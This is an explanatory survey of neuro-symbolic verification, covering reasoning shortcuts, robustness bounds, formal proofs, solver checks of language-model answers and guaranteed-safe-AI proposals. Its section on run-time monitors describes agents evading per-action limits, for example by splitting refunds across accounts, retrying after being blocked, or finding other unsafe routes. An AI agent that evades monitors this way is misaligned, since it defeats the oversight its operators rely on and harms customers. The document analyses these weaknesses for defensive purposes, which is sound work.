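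None of these is a general solution. Marconato and colleagues report that researchers had tried four of ten known remedies, including concept labels and labelled examples, on BDD-OIA, a set of real driving images, and that none removed every shortcut. Large pretrained models could supply the labels more cheaply than people, but they sometimes get even basic visual concepts wrong.

Another approach is to try to identify which symbols are affected by the shortcuts that remain. A method called bears trains a group of networks on the same task and encourages them to use different concepts. If the networks all agree on green lights but disagree about pedestrians and red lights, a user knows to distrust the symbols for pedestrians and red lights. The developer can then spend the labelling budget on those symbols. In tests, groups of 5 to 10 networks were enough.

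A single network usually gives no such warning. Suppose two images show a 1 and a 0, and they are labeled only as different digits. "1 and 0" and "0 and 1" fit the label equally well, so the network should give each reading a probability of 0.5. But most designs predict each digit independently, and two 50–50 predictions would give 0.25 to each of the four combinations, including "0 and 0" and "1 and 1", which contradict the label. Training therefore pushes the network toward high confidence in one reading, even if it is the wrong one.

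Finding one shortcut takes much less work than ruling them all out. If the car reports a red light whenever it sees a pedestrian, one labelled photograph of a pedestrian at a green light is enough to reveal the shortcut. To bound the rate of rarer errors, the assessor needs a random sample of scenes with pedestrians, which someone has to label, and each further symbol needs its own labelled sample.

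### Information leakage in concept models

Concept bottleneck models have a related problem. Their concepts can be correct and still carry information that their names don't mention.

Suppose an expense model has a concept called "legible". The network gives it a value of 0.97 for clear receipts from one favoured supplier and 0.93 for equally clear receipts from others. Both look like "yes" in the log. The final classifier multiplies the value by 100, subtracts 95 and approves the claim if the result is positive. The favoured supplier scores +2 and the others −2, so the decision depends on the supplier even though none of the model's concepts is about suppliers.

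This can happen when a developer trains both parts together, because training then rewards the network for passing on anything that helps predict the clerks' past decisions. Rounding each concept to 0 or 1 removes this particular leak, but it lowers accuracy if the list of concepts leaves out something the decision needs. Other information can still leak through, because 20 rounded concepts can form about a million different codes.

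An assessor can test for leakage by replacing the network's concept values with correct ones supplied by people. If the final decisions get worse, the classifier probably relied on something other than the named concepts.

The final step can also be wrong, because most concept models learn it from data. Suppose a model must classify the sum of two digits as odd or even, but its training examples never pair an even first digit with an odd second one. The rule "the sum is odd if the first digit is odd and the second is even" fits every example but gives the wrong answer for the missing pair. Marconato and colleagues call failures that can involve both wrong concepts and wrong rules *joint reasoning shortcuts*, and report that labelling the concepts doesn't necessarily produce the right rule. Readable rules still help, because an assessor can see that this one treats the two digits differently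 for no good reason.

### Accuracy and the work of writing rules

Readable models aren't always less accurate. Guo and colleagues cite a model for predicting diabetes, built from logical rules with learned thresholds, that was right 80.5 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for a random forest (a large collection of decision trees). They also cite a concept model that beat a standard image transformer on medical images. The developers of the readable systems made these comparisons and chose what to compare against, but the results do show that a readable model can compete when medicine already has names for the relevant concepts.

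A fixed list of concepts can still limit a model's accuracy. In another medical system that Guo and colleagues cite, letting the model find concepts beyond the list raised accuracy by 2 to 5 percent. But nobody chose those extra concepts in advance, so someone has to work out what they mean before an assessor can rely on them.

Writing the rules is additional work. In welfare law, experts have traditionally encoded statutes by hand and had to update the rules as the law changes, and different analysts may encode the same law differently, as Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026) describe in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*. For California's food assistance programme, Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla used a language model to help turn the regulations into formal rules, then used a solver to check the explanations in 50 disputed cases.

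Using a language model to write the rules saves labour, but the rules may contain the model's mistakes. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla note that models without strict instructions often produce rules that look plausible but are invalid or no longer match the meaning of the law. Checking such a rule is still easier than checking a neural network, because a lawyer can compare it with the statute once, before anyone uses it.

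Explicit rules work best when a decision depends on a few facts that people can name, as with the 500-euro cap. Purely neural systems work better for open-ended tasks such as conversation, where nobody can write the rules down. Many real policies fall in between. If the company also refuses "unreasonable" dinners, that rule is easy to read, but the outcome depends almost entirely on which dinners the neural network classifies as unreasonable.

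## Verifying a system with neural and symbolic parts

Proving the 500-euro rule correct is not enough to certify the expense system, because the network can still pass the rule a wrong total. The assessor therefore has to determine whether, in the system as a whole, a change of limited size in the input can alter the final decision.

Checking the symbols one at a time doesn't show whether the system's output will change. In the digit-addition example, the network read the first image as a 3 with probability 0.7 and a 5 with probability 0.3, and the second as a 5 with probability 0.6 and a 3 with probability 0.4. The most likely sum was 8. If a smudge swaps the two probabilities for the second image, its most likely digit becomes 3, but the most likely sum is still 8, with probability 0.46, because "5 and 3" also adds up to 8.

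A system can also refuse a claim when each required fact is more likely true than false. Suppose it approves a claim if the probability of "legible and within the cap" is above 0.5, and it calculates that probability by multiplying the probabilities of the two facts. With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, the product is 0.56 and the system approves the claim. With 0.7 and 0.6, the product is 0.42 and the system refuses it.

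### Pushing intervals through the rules

*A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification* (Manginas, Manginas and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that directly bounds the final answer of probabilistic systems like DeepProbLog.

1. A compiler turns the rules into a circuit of simple arithmetic. "And" becomes multiplication and "not" becomes 1 − x. "Or" becomes addition, once the compiler has rewritten the rules so that the alternatives can't both be true. This happens once, before any input arrives.
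2. The developer attaches the circuit to the network's outputs, so that the network and the rules form one long calculation in a file format that verifiers already read.
3. For a given image, every pixel may change by up to ε. A verifier that propagates bounds finds an interval for each symbol's probability and carries the intervals on through the circuit.
4. The decision is stable if the lower bound for its answer is above the upper bound for every other answer. For a yes-or-no question, the lower bound only has to be above 0.5.

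Let A be "the receipt is legible" and B "the total is within the cap". Suppose the verifier finds that, whatever the allowed change, P(A) stays between 0.90 and 0.95 and P(B) between 0.80 and 0.90. The circuit for "A and B" multiplies them:

$$0.90 \times 0.80 = 0.72 \;\le\; P(A \text{ and } B) \;\le\; 0.95 \times 0.90 = 0.855.$$

If the company approves claims above 0.7, the system approves every altered photograph in the region. If the company approves only claims above 0.75, the verifier can't determine whether the system approves them all.

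Multiplying the probabilities assumes that A and B are independent. Without that assumption, the same intervals allow any probability from 0.70 to 0.90. The proof holds even if A and B are dependent, because it concerns the number the system computes, but that number may then be a poor estimate of how likely the claim is to be in order.

Intervals also become too wide when a probability appears twice in the circuit. For "A or B", the circuit computes P(A) + (1 − P(A)) × P(B), and the interval method gives a range of 0.94 to 1.04, while the true range is 0.98 to 0.995. The upper bound exceeds 1 because the method uses 0.95 for P(A) in the first term and 0.90 in the second. The bound is still sound, but errors like this grow as the circuit gets larger.

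### Why exact bounds are so hard to compute

The circuit's output changes linearly with each probability when the others are fixed. The highest and lowest outputs therefore occur at corners, where every probability is at one end of its interval. A solver can quickly check the four corners for "A or B", but 40 symbols give about a trillion corners.

That is the easier half of the problem, because it assumes somebody has already compiled the rules into a circuit. Without the circuit, finding the answer's probability at even one corner means adding up the probabilities of all the combinations of facts that lead to it, and 40 yes-or-no facts also have about a trillion combinations.

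The published version of *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (Manginas, Manginas and colleagues, 2025) shows that a yes-or-no version of this computation is NP^PP-complete. NP covers searches in which a proposed solution is easy to check. PP covers counting questions, such as whether more than half of all combinations make a formula true. NP^PP covers searches in which checking a proposed solution may involve answering such counting questions, and a "complete" problem is among the hardest of these.

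One run is enough to confirm a counterexample for a network alone, but when the system also has uncompiled rules, even confirming that a proposed setting of the probabilities breaks the property can be very hard. Compiling the rules into a circuit moves the counting to the start, so the developer does it only once, although the circuit may be enormous. Each input still requires a search over corners. Like the NP-completeness of network verification, this hardness is a worst-case result, and small rule sets can be easy.

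### Adding digits and braking for red lights

The preprint by Manginas and colleagues compares intervals with exact circuit bounds on the task of adding several handwritten digits. The network that reads the digits has two convolutional and two ordinary layers, and it classifies 98 percent of single digits correctly. The table shows the share of test sums that each method certified when every pixel could change by up to 0.001.

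| Digits in the sum | Exact bounds for the circuit | Intervals throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.60% | 90.60% |
| 3 | 86.17% | 86.11% |
| 4 | 81.33% | 81.21% |
| 5 | 78.31% | 76.67% |

The intervals lose very little here. Much of the decline down the table occurs because a digit reader that is right on 98 percent of digits gets all five right only about 90 percent of the time, even with unchanged images. The "exact" column is exact only for the circuit, since both methods use intervals for the network itself.

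The difference in computing time is much larger. With changes of up to 0.01, the exact method could not finish a single five-digit sum in 72 hours, although its solver could use up to 1,024 threads. The interval method ran on one thread and finished every experiment. Marabou, an exact solver for neural networks, couldn't process the combined system because it didn't support some of the system's operations. On the digit reader alone, it took 314 seconds per image, several orders of magnitude longer than the interval method needed for the whole system.

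Manginas and colleagues then tried real dashcam footage. One network detects red lights and cars ahead, and another chooses between braking and accelerating. Each has six layers and takes an image of 240 by 320 pixels in colour, which is about 230,000 numbers. The rules require the car to brake if there is a red light or a car in front, and to do exactly one of braking and accelerating. They compile to

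$$P(\text{rules hold}) = P(\text{brake}) + P(\text{accelerate})\,(1 - P(\text{red}))\,(1 - P(\text{car})).$$

An image counts as certified if this stays above 0.5 for every allowed change. Each one took about 0.09 seconds.

| Largest change per pixel | Images certified |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.82% |
| 0.00005 | 92.68% |
| 0.0001 | 82.64% |
| 0.0005 | 6.21% |
| 0.001 | 0% |

These changes are tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image can record is about 0.004, four times the change at which the method certified nothing. The experiment shows that the calculation is fast enough for realistic images, but the certificates would be of no practical use against dirt or glare. Manginas and colleagues expect that tighter bounds and networks trained to be easy to verify will allow larger changes to be certified.

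The property is also weaker than it sounds, because it only requires the two networks to agree. Suppose the car approaches a red light that neither network detects, so that P(red) and P(car) are both 0.05 and P(accelerate) is 0.95. The formula gives 0.91. The car drives through the light, and the system could still get a certificate for that image, because the rules hold for the symbols the networks output. A system that relies on a reasoning shortcut would pass for the same reason.

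### Letting another network say what a stop sign is

What the braking property lacks is a definition of a red light that doesn't come from the system under test. Nobody can write one as a formula over pixels. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, propose using a separately trained network as the definition. Let f be the network that drives the car and g a "specification network" trained only to recognise stop signs. The property becomes

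$$\text{if } g(x) = \text{yes, then } f(x) = \text{decelerate}, \quad \text{for every image } x.$$

The verifier encodes both networks as equations over the same image x and searches for an image on which g outputs "yes" and f outputs anything other than "decelerate". This required only modest changes to Marabou.

Such a proof is useful only if g is accurate. If g never detects a stop sign, any car satisfies the property. If g misses stop signs covered in snow, f can ignore them too and still satisfy the property. f also has to brake for every image that g mistakes for a stop sign. Xie and colleagues advise training g on different data from f, preferably with a different architecture, so that the two are less likely to make the same mistakes. They suggest that regulators or testing bodies such as Germany's TÜV could publish specification networks for everyone to use.

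If the property holds for every image, f can fail to brake for a stop sign only where g misses it. If g misses none of 2,995 random stop signs, an assessor can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that f fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000. Testing f directly would give the same bound without any proof. The proof is useful when there are many versions of f, because a regulator could test g once and each new version would then need only a new proof, as long as the stop signs on the road don't change.

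That is still some way off. Xie and colleagues ran 2,200 verification tasks on networks with 5 to 35 neurons in each hidden layer, and shrank the traffic-sign images to 16 by 16 pixels. On the traffic signs, all the networks provably agreed with g about the class it was trained to recognise. On handwritten digits, the verifier found a counterexample in every case but one, where it ran out of time. Xie and colleagues think the low resolution explains the good result on signs.

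Because the property covers every possible image, a counterexample may be meaningless noise that g classifies as a stop sign. Xie and colleagues address this with another network, an autoencoder trained to reproduce its training images. If it reproduces an image badly, the image is probably unlike the training data, and the property can exclude it. The certificate then also depends on the autoencoder, since the property might exclude an unusual but real stop sign.

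### One specification for training, verification and proof

Definitions are much easier when the inputs are physical quantities. The harder task is then to connect a proof about the network to a proof about the machine it controls. Komendantskaya (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, uses that term for a program that contains a network and comes with a proof in three parts:

- The network has some property of its own, stated in the scaled numbers it works with.
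- That property implies another in real units, such as metres.
- Any component with the property in real units makes the whole program safe.

No single tool does all of this well. Proof assistants, which check human-written proofs line by line, can be used to reason about the machine. But *Vehicle*, by Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, reports that the largest network anyone had verified entirely inside one had a few hundred neurons. Network verifiers can handle far larger networks but can't be used to reason about roads or wind. Developers usually write the specification separately for training, for the verifier and for the proof assistant, and then have to trust that all three versions mean the same thing. Daggitt and colleagues call the missing connection the *embedding gap*. Their language, Vehicle, is meant to close it by translating one specification for all three uses.

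In the example, a car drives along a straight road 6 metres wide in a crosswind. At each time step, a sensor measures the car's distance from the centre line, and a small network changes the car's sideways speed. The wind never shifts by more than 1 unit per step, and the sensor is accurate to within 0.25 metres. The claim to prove is that the car never leaves the road.

Let r be the current sensor reading, r′ the previous one and c the network's output. The requirement on the network is

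$$\text{if } |r| \le 3.25 \text{ and } |r'| \le 3.25, \text{ then } |\,c + 2r - r'\,| < 1.25.$$

The expression 2r − r′ gives the car's next position if it kept drifting at the same rate. If the readings were 1.5 and then 2 metres, the next would be 2.5 metres, so the network has to steer the car back by 1.25 to 3.75 metres.

The limit of 1.25 metres allows for sensor errors and wind. The sensor errors can shift the prediction by at most 0.75 metres, because the current reading counts twice, and the wind can add another metre. The car therefore ends up less than 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3 metres from the centre, still on the road. Its next reading is then below 3.25 metres, and the same argument applies at the following step.

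Vehicle uses the requirement in three ways.

1. For training, it produces a penalty that grows with the size of the violation. Like other logical penalties, it guarantees nothing.
2. For verification, it produces two queries for Marabou, one for each side on which the expression could go beyond its limit. The network works with readings scaled from 0 to 1, so 3.25 metres becomes 0.90625, and Vehicle does this conversion itself. If Marabou finds no solution to either query, the requirement holds. If it finds one, Vehicle translates the counterexample back into metres.
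3. For the proof about the car, it exports the requirement to the proof assistant Agda, where the step-by-step argument above becomes a formal proof.

Daggitt and colleagues completed all the steps for a network with three layers, and believe it was the first modular proof of a whole neuro-symbolic program to combine a network verifier with a proof assistant. They call the scenario a toy. Several links in the chain still rest on trust:

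| Link | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The real wind and sensor stay within their limits | An assumption |
| A network that meets the requirement keeps the car on the road | A proof that Agda checks |
| The penalty and the queries match the specification | A proof in Agda about the translation; the compiler that users run is written in Haskell |
| The queries have no solution | Marabou's answer, which Agda accepts unchecked |
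| The exported Agda code matches the specification | No formal proof |
| The network file has not changed since verification | A stored fingerprint of the file |
| The deployed network behaves like its real-number model | An assumption |

Marabou's answer is the link closest to being solved. Marabou works with sets of linear inequalities, and when a set has no solution, some weighted sum of its inequalities is an obvious contradiction. For example, x ≤ 1 and x ≥ 1.5 add up to 0.5 ≤ 0. Marabou can write out the weights for every case it considers, and a small program can check them. Komendantskaya reports that the first such checker was written in C++ and had not been proved correct. Researchers then rebuilt it in the theorem prover Imandra, with exact arithmetic and a proof that the checker works. In 2025, Vehicle did not yet use the rebuilt checker.

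Vehicle can verify only what Marabou can, which restricts it to linear conditions. It would reject, as written, the condition in Komendantskaya's own example, where a car's safe following distance depends on the square of the speed difference between it and the car ahead. The language also needs a specification in meaningful quantities, so Daggitt and colleagues say it doesn't easily apply to computer vision or natural language.

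If a camera replaced the crosswind car's sensor, the limit of 0.25 metres would become a claim about a vision network, and the assessor could only bound how often a reading falls outside it. After a single such reading, the proof would no longer guarantee that the car stays on the road, though it might well do so.

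## Checking a language model's outputs with symbolic tools

Language models can read text that no rule engine can process, but they apply rules unreliably. In one neuro-symbolic design, the model therefore proposes an answer or action, and a solver, rule engine or proof checker accepts or rejects it. These tools work only on formulas, so the text must be translated first, and in most current designs a language model does this too.

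### From a benefits notice to a verdict

Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla trace one case from California's food assistance programme through every step. San Diego County stopped a man's benefits, explaining that his gross income was above the limit for a household of one. The researchers wanted to know whether this explanation justifies the decision.

1. OpenAI's o1 model translates the regulation into a formula: if gross income exceeds the limit for the household's size, the applicant is not eligible. The system stores the formula with its section number, 63-409.111.
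2. A program takes the facts from the record of the appeal hearing. The man earned $728.11 a month and received $1,950.30 in unemployment benefit, $2,678.41 in total. The program sets the limit at $2,082.
3. o1 translates the county's explanation into a formula, which here has the same form as the regulation.
4. An SMT solver looks for a way to make all these formulas and the decision "not eligible" true together. It finds one and returns "satisfiable".

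"Satisfiable" only means that the formulas don't contradict the decision. If the man's income had been $1,000, the rule would not have applied to him, and "not eligible" would still have been consistent with the rule. With only these formulas, the solver would have accepted a wrongful termination.

A second query that tests the opposite answer solves this problem. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla replaced "not eligible" with "eligible" to test whether their system detects errors. The solver found no solution and pointed to section 63-409.111. Since the rule and the facts exclude "eligible", "not eligible" follows from them. At $1,000, both queries would return "satisfiable", so a reviewer could see that this rule doesn't support the decision.

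They ran all 50 cases this way, with both the real and the reversed decision, and report that about 98 percent of the verdicts were right. A reversed decision is a crude error, though, so the test doesn't show whether the system would detect a notice that quotes the wrong income limit.

### What the solver proves

Let R be the formal rules, P the formal facts and C the formal conclusion. The solver can prove that

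$$R \wedge P \models C,$$

which means that C is true whenever R and P are. If the solver is sound, this is a deterministic guarantee. It doesn't cover whether R means what the regulation means, whether P matches the record, or whether the record is true.

In the example, the county used an income limit of $1,354, the ordinary limit for one person. The higher limit of $2,082 applies to households with "modified categorical eligibility". The man's income was above both limits, so the verdict is the same under either. If his income were $1,700, the two limits would lead to opposite verdicts, and the solver cannot determine which one applies.

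Contradictory rules are even more dangerous, because in classical logic every conclusion follows from a contradiction. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, give an example from an airline's refund policy. The policy first denies refunds to passengers who did not take a flight that operated, and only later lists exceptions, such as passengers the airline refused to board. An automatic translation missed the connection and produced two unconditional rules, so passengers who were refused boarding were both entitled and not entitled to a refund. A checker that tested only whether an answer follows from the rules would approve both "yes" and "no". The system An and colleagues built at Amazon therefore first checks whether the facts contradict the rules and, if they do, returns "impossible".

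### Formulas that parse but mean something else

A translation is syntactically correct if the solver can parse it and semantically correct if it means the same as the text. A computer can detect syntactic errors and prompt the model to try again. Semantic errors are harder to find because the solver still accepts the formula and returns a verdict.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) surveys 38 studies and concludes that translations are usually valid in form but often wrong in meaning. On one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of translations into PDDL, a language for describing planning problems, were correct in meaning.

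*NeuroSTAR* (2026) reports much better results for a logic that describes the order of events. Several generators propose formulas, and the system uses differences in meaning between the formulas to correct them. It was right 96.4 percent of the time on one strictly filtered test set and 100 percent on another. However, its developers had removed 48 percent of the original benchmark data after finding ambiguities and inconsistencies. An insurer can't remove the unclear parts of its policy documents in the same way. With real driving laws, the main problem was that the formulas lacked symbols for things the laws mention.

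An and colleagues compared how well several systems judge whether an answer follows from a document. They ran each of 563 test answers three times, which gave 1,689 decisions.

| System | No usable formula | Approved, of 1,131 answers that follow | Approved, of 558 that don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic-LM | 1,149 | 210 | 33 |
| LINC | 696 | 75 | 1 |
| Proof of Thought | 0 | 817 | 189 |
| Amazon's checker, one translation | 1 | 317 | 27 |
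| Amazon's checker, three must agree | 5 | 169 | 10 |
| Three language-model judges that must agree | Not applicable | 366 | 30 |

Proof of Thought always produced a usable formula but approved a third of the answers it should have rejected. LINC failed to produce a formula in 41 percent of cases but wrongly approved only one answer. A low rate of failed translations is therefore not evidence that the translations are correct.

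In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett propose a way to look for semantic errors without the correct formula. A model translates a sentence into a formula, the formula back into English, and the English into a second formula. A formal tool then checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. They tested this on two Texas legal codes. A mismatch shows that at least one step went wrong, but a match is weaker evidence, because if the first step wrongly set the income limit at $2,082, the later steps could preserve that number.

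### Amazon's claim of 99 percent accuracy

Amazon sells its checker as Automated Reasoning checks, part of its Bedrock service for building AI applications. A language model turns a company's policy document into formal rules, which experts can correct. Three language models then separately translate each chatbot answer into premises and a conclusion. By default, the system gives a verdict only if all three translations mean the same thing.

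An and colleagues describe a senior with $35.40 who asks a chatbot whether he can visit a park in low season. The chatbot says he can't. With the senior discount, a processing fee and tax, admission costs $35.75, so the answer looks right. But the park also sells credits for 60 cents, each worth a dollar of admission. Using 15 of them reduces his discount but brings the total down to $35.34. The solver found this possibility and returned "satisfiable", meaning that the chatbot's answer could be right or wrong depending on something it doesn't mention. Two Claude models accepted the answer as valid.

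Amazon's public claims about Automated Reasoning checks have changed. In December 2024, AWS promised verifiable proof that a response is accurate and described the tools as "not guessing or predicting accuracy" in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024). The following August, it claimed "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses from LLMs" in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025). It repeated the "up to 99%" figure in June 2026 in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026).

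An and colleagues' results don't support that description. Their headline figure is 99.4 percent "soundness," which is 1 minus the share of all decisions that are wrong approvals. A checker that rejected every answer would score 100 percent on this measure. Amazon's checker made 10 wrong approvals in 1,689 decisions, but it approved only 179 answers, so 5.6 percent of its approvals were wrong. It detected only 15 percent of the correct responses, and its accuracy, the share of verdicts that were right, was 42 percent.

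An and colleagues defend their measure, soundness, by arguing that wrong approvals do the most harm in regulated industries and that a rejected answer can go back to the model or to a person. That is a good reason to accept many false rejections, but the measure also depends on how often the chatbot is right. The checker approved 1.8 percent of the answers it should have rejected, so if all of a chatbot's answers were wrong, the measured soundness would be 98.2 percent.

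Requiring three translations to agree reduced wrong approvals from 27 to 10. If the models made mistakes independently, agreement would have eliminated nearly all the wrong approvals, since an error rate of 4.8 percent cubed is about 1 in 9,000. The models may share some misreadings. All three also rely on the same formal rules, which nobody had corrected in this test, so a mistake in the rules affects every translation.

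In a separate study of the airline's policy, experts spent several hours correcting the rules. The checker then approved 20 of 44 correct answers, up from 11, and none of 18 wrong ones, down from 2. This is encouraging, but with only 18 wrong answers tested, the rate of approving wrong answers could still be as high as about 15 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Only about a third of the tests were new to the people who corrected the rules. Larger documents would also take longer to check; one with 274 pages produced 1,467 rules.

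All these figures come from Amazon, which has not released its version of the test data. No one seems to have published an independent test of the product.

### When a rule engine helps

The table also leaves it unclear how much the solver itself contributes. Three language-model judges that had to agree made about the same trade-off as Amazon's checker with a single translation. The checker's verdict is easier to review because it includes the formulas and the rules behind them, but it isn't clearly more accurate.

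Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) isolate the effect of the rule engine in *Structured Decomposition for LLM Reasoning*. Eleven language models extracted facts from texts for three tasks, and then either a rule engine or the model itself combined the facts into an answer. The rule engine raised the average F1, a score that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, from 70.1 to 79.8 percent.

The gain varied widely. For clinical trial eligibility, F1 rose from about 55 to 74 percent. For hearsay, the legal question of whether someone is offering an out-of-court statement as proof of what it asserts, it rose by less than a point. The model still has to decide what the statement is meant to prove, which is the hard part. The clinical result is also weak evidence about complex rules, because one of the facts the model had to extract, whether the statement follows from the trial's criteria, is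 almost the whole question.

Rules can also make results much worse when they don't determine the answer. In a test on diagnosing respiratory infections, where the same symptoms can fit several illnesses, the rule-based method had an F1 of 0.145, compared with 0.979 for a model shown a few examples.

### Logic for some claims and similarity for others

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) describes HAIMEDA, a system that drafts reports on damaged medical devices and runs locally to keep the data private. The system doesn't translate everything into logic.

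Before the model writes anything, a logic program checks that the model has enough information. To describe the damage, for example, the model needs the device's category and either its type and serial number or the party involved and a description of the damage. Otherwise, the model doesn't run. After the model writes its text, another program compares the dates and serial numbers with those in the source. It accepts a date in a different format but flags a serial number that differs by one character. For free text, it calculates how similar each statement is to the source and refers doubtful ones to the user.

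HAIMEDA detected over 83 percent of invented structured facts and 72 percent of invented statements in free text, and it cut the time needed to write a report by 30 percent. Comparing two serial numbers is reliable, so it probably missed some structured facts because it failed to find them in the text. Comparing sentences by similarity is less reliable, because a sentence and its negation have almost the same words.

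### Certificates that list their assumptions

In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, Koomullil (2026) proposes attaching a formal proof to each answer, written for the proof assistant Lean 4. Koomullil draws a "trust boundary" between the language models, whose outputs the proof takes as given, and the calculations that use those outputs.

Suppose a medical assistant recommends a drug. One model splits the recommendation into separate claims, and another scores how strongly the sources support or contradict each claim. The certificate proves that the program added up these scores correctly and would have blocked the answer if too many claims were contradicted, but not that the second model detected every contradiction. Lean can list the assumptions behind a proof, so a hospital can see that the certificate depends on the second model and decide whether to accept it.

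Koomullil tested this on passages with deliberately inserted contradictions. The system caught all of them and wrongly blocked 6.4 percent of the other answers. A simpler method based on text similarity had to block 26.6 percent of the other answers to catch every contradiction. These results come from the fifth version of the test protocol, and Koomullil had revised the hypotheses along the way.

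In another test, an agent worked with files in an isolated environment. The system blocked 67 percent of inserted unsafe actions, compared with 28 percent for a list of forbidden patterns, but fell short of the 95 percent target set for it. It checked each action only against conditions someone had written, and these didn't cover the remaining unsafe actions. Developers can use the logs to find which conditions to add, as Koomullil points out, and this helps with attacks they have already seen.

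### Monitors for agents

Checking an agent's actions can be easier than checking prose, because a tool call such as "refund order 17, 450 euros" is already structured. A run-time monitor sits between the agent and its tools and blocks any call that breaks a rule. Dantas and colleagues consider run-time monitoring the most mature way to enforce safety rules on agents. In one study of household agents, it reduced unsafe actions by 65 percent.

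The guarantees cover only single actions or short sequences. A monitor can easily enforce the rule that an agent must verify a customer's identity before opening an account, because it only has to record whether the check has happened. It can also easily enforce a limit on each refund, but the agent can get around the limit by splitting a large refund into smaller ones. The monitor could catch this by keeping a running total for each customer, but not if the agent spreads the refunds over several accounts. A monitor also can't make an agent take a required action, such as telling the customer that a refund has failed.

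Dantas and colleagues therefore prefer to measure the *safe success rate*, the share of all tasks an agent completes correctly without breaking a safety rule. They report one study on τ-Bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks, in which monitors blocked 94 percent of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes.

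If a monitor has a 94 percent chance of stopping each unsafe attempt, independent of the others, and a blocked agent keeps trying, the chance that at least one of 12 attempts gets through is 52 percent. An agent that gives up after being blocked is safer, but it doesn't finish the task. A certificate that reports only the share of blocked actions wouldn't reveal either problem.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Dantas and colleagues note that the estimate comes from one study and needs independent replication. They give seven of the nine main claims in their survey the lowest certainty rating, which means further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures.

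### The model's reasoning remains unread

An outside checker makes an individual output accountable. As with other rule-based designs, an applicant who loses benefits can use the log to dispute a particular number. With an outside checker, the applicant can also dispute the translation of a particular rule. Another solver can repeat the proof. The proof doesn't depend on how the model produced its answer, so it remains valid if the vendor later replaces the model.

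A proof that one of a model's answers is correct provides little evidence about its next answer. A model might get an ordinary benefits case right by imitating similar cases, then fail on an applicant with unusual income. A symbolic checker may catch that error, but estimating how often such errors will happen still requires a sample of cases.

*VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2026) checks the reasoning a model writes before its answer. It translates each step into logic, identifies the premises the step relies on and checks whether the step follows from them. This can expose a faulty argument for a correct answer. But a valid argument would pass the check even if the model reached its answer in another way.

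The checker also covers only the parts of an answer it can translate. A chatbot might state the refund rule correctly and then advise the customer to lie on the form. If the formal rules have no symbols for that advice, the solver can't check it. Amazon's checker reports any text it can't translate in a separate finding, and the company using the checker must decide whether to show that text to customers.

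## The dispute over proofs of safety for general-purpose AI

Some researchers want to go much further than checking the parts of an answer that a solver can handle. They would formalise harm, and enough of the world to work out which outputs cause it, and let an AI system act only with a proof that its actions are acceptably safe. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) named this family of proposals in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The paper's 17 authors include Clark Barrett, who worked on Reluplex, and Wing.

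### World model, specification and verifier

Suppose an AI system controls how much chlorine a waterworks adds to a town's supply. If the controller is a small network, an ordinary verifier might prove that it never orders more than 5 kilograms an hour. But whether the tap water is safe to drink also depends on the flow, the temperature and the pipes. Dalrymple and colleagues want to prove properties of outcomes as well as outputs, which requires three components.

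- The **world model** is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world. Here it would predict the chlorine level at each tap for each dose.
- The **safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable. It could require that the chance of any tap exceeding the legal limit stays below one in a million per year. Dalrymple and colleagues want society to set such limits, ideally by collective deliberation.
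- The **verifier** shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model, and issues a certificate that others can check.

The world model has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Where it can't be exact, it should allow too many possibilities rather than too few.

The verifier may check each output instead of the weights, so the AI system can stay opaque. Steve Omohundro, one of the paper's authors, describes a gatekeeper that lets an action through only if the AI supplies a proof that the action meets the specification. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains a widely used software-testing library, points out that even a small language model is far too large for verifiers, and that proofs about real numbers don't apply to a model that rounds its calculations. The gatekeeper answers this particular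 objection because it doesn't need a proof about the model.

The word "guaranteed" can refer to a deterministic proof or to something weaker, such as a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept an estimate of such a bound, as long as it converges with more computation. The estimate's remaining error may be unknown when the computation stops, so a certifier shouldn't treat the estimate like a proof.

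They also grade world models by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; the training data and the system's design contain hidden assumptions about the world |
| 1 | A trained simulator that works as a black box |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test by checking whether it takes human-made models seriously enough |
| 3 | Causal models, possibly machine-made, that human experts have fully audited |
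| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world |

Level 5 can be the easiest to reach, even though it looks the most ambitious, because a property that holds in every possible world is usually modest. For example, the limit of 5 kilograms an hour holds whatever the pipes are like. A claim about the water at the tap needs a model of the pipes, and a claim about how many residents will fall ill also needs a model of the residents.

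The levels for specifications run from nothing at all to a complete account of human wishes:

| Level | Safety specification |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Human judges follow their intuitions and preferences |
| 2 | A text in ordinary language, which a black-box AI system interprets |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for a few limited properties |
| 4 | Logical formulas in which neural networks define some of the terms |
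| 5 | A formal specification that AI assembles from parts, each audited by people |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties |
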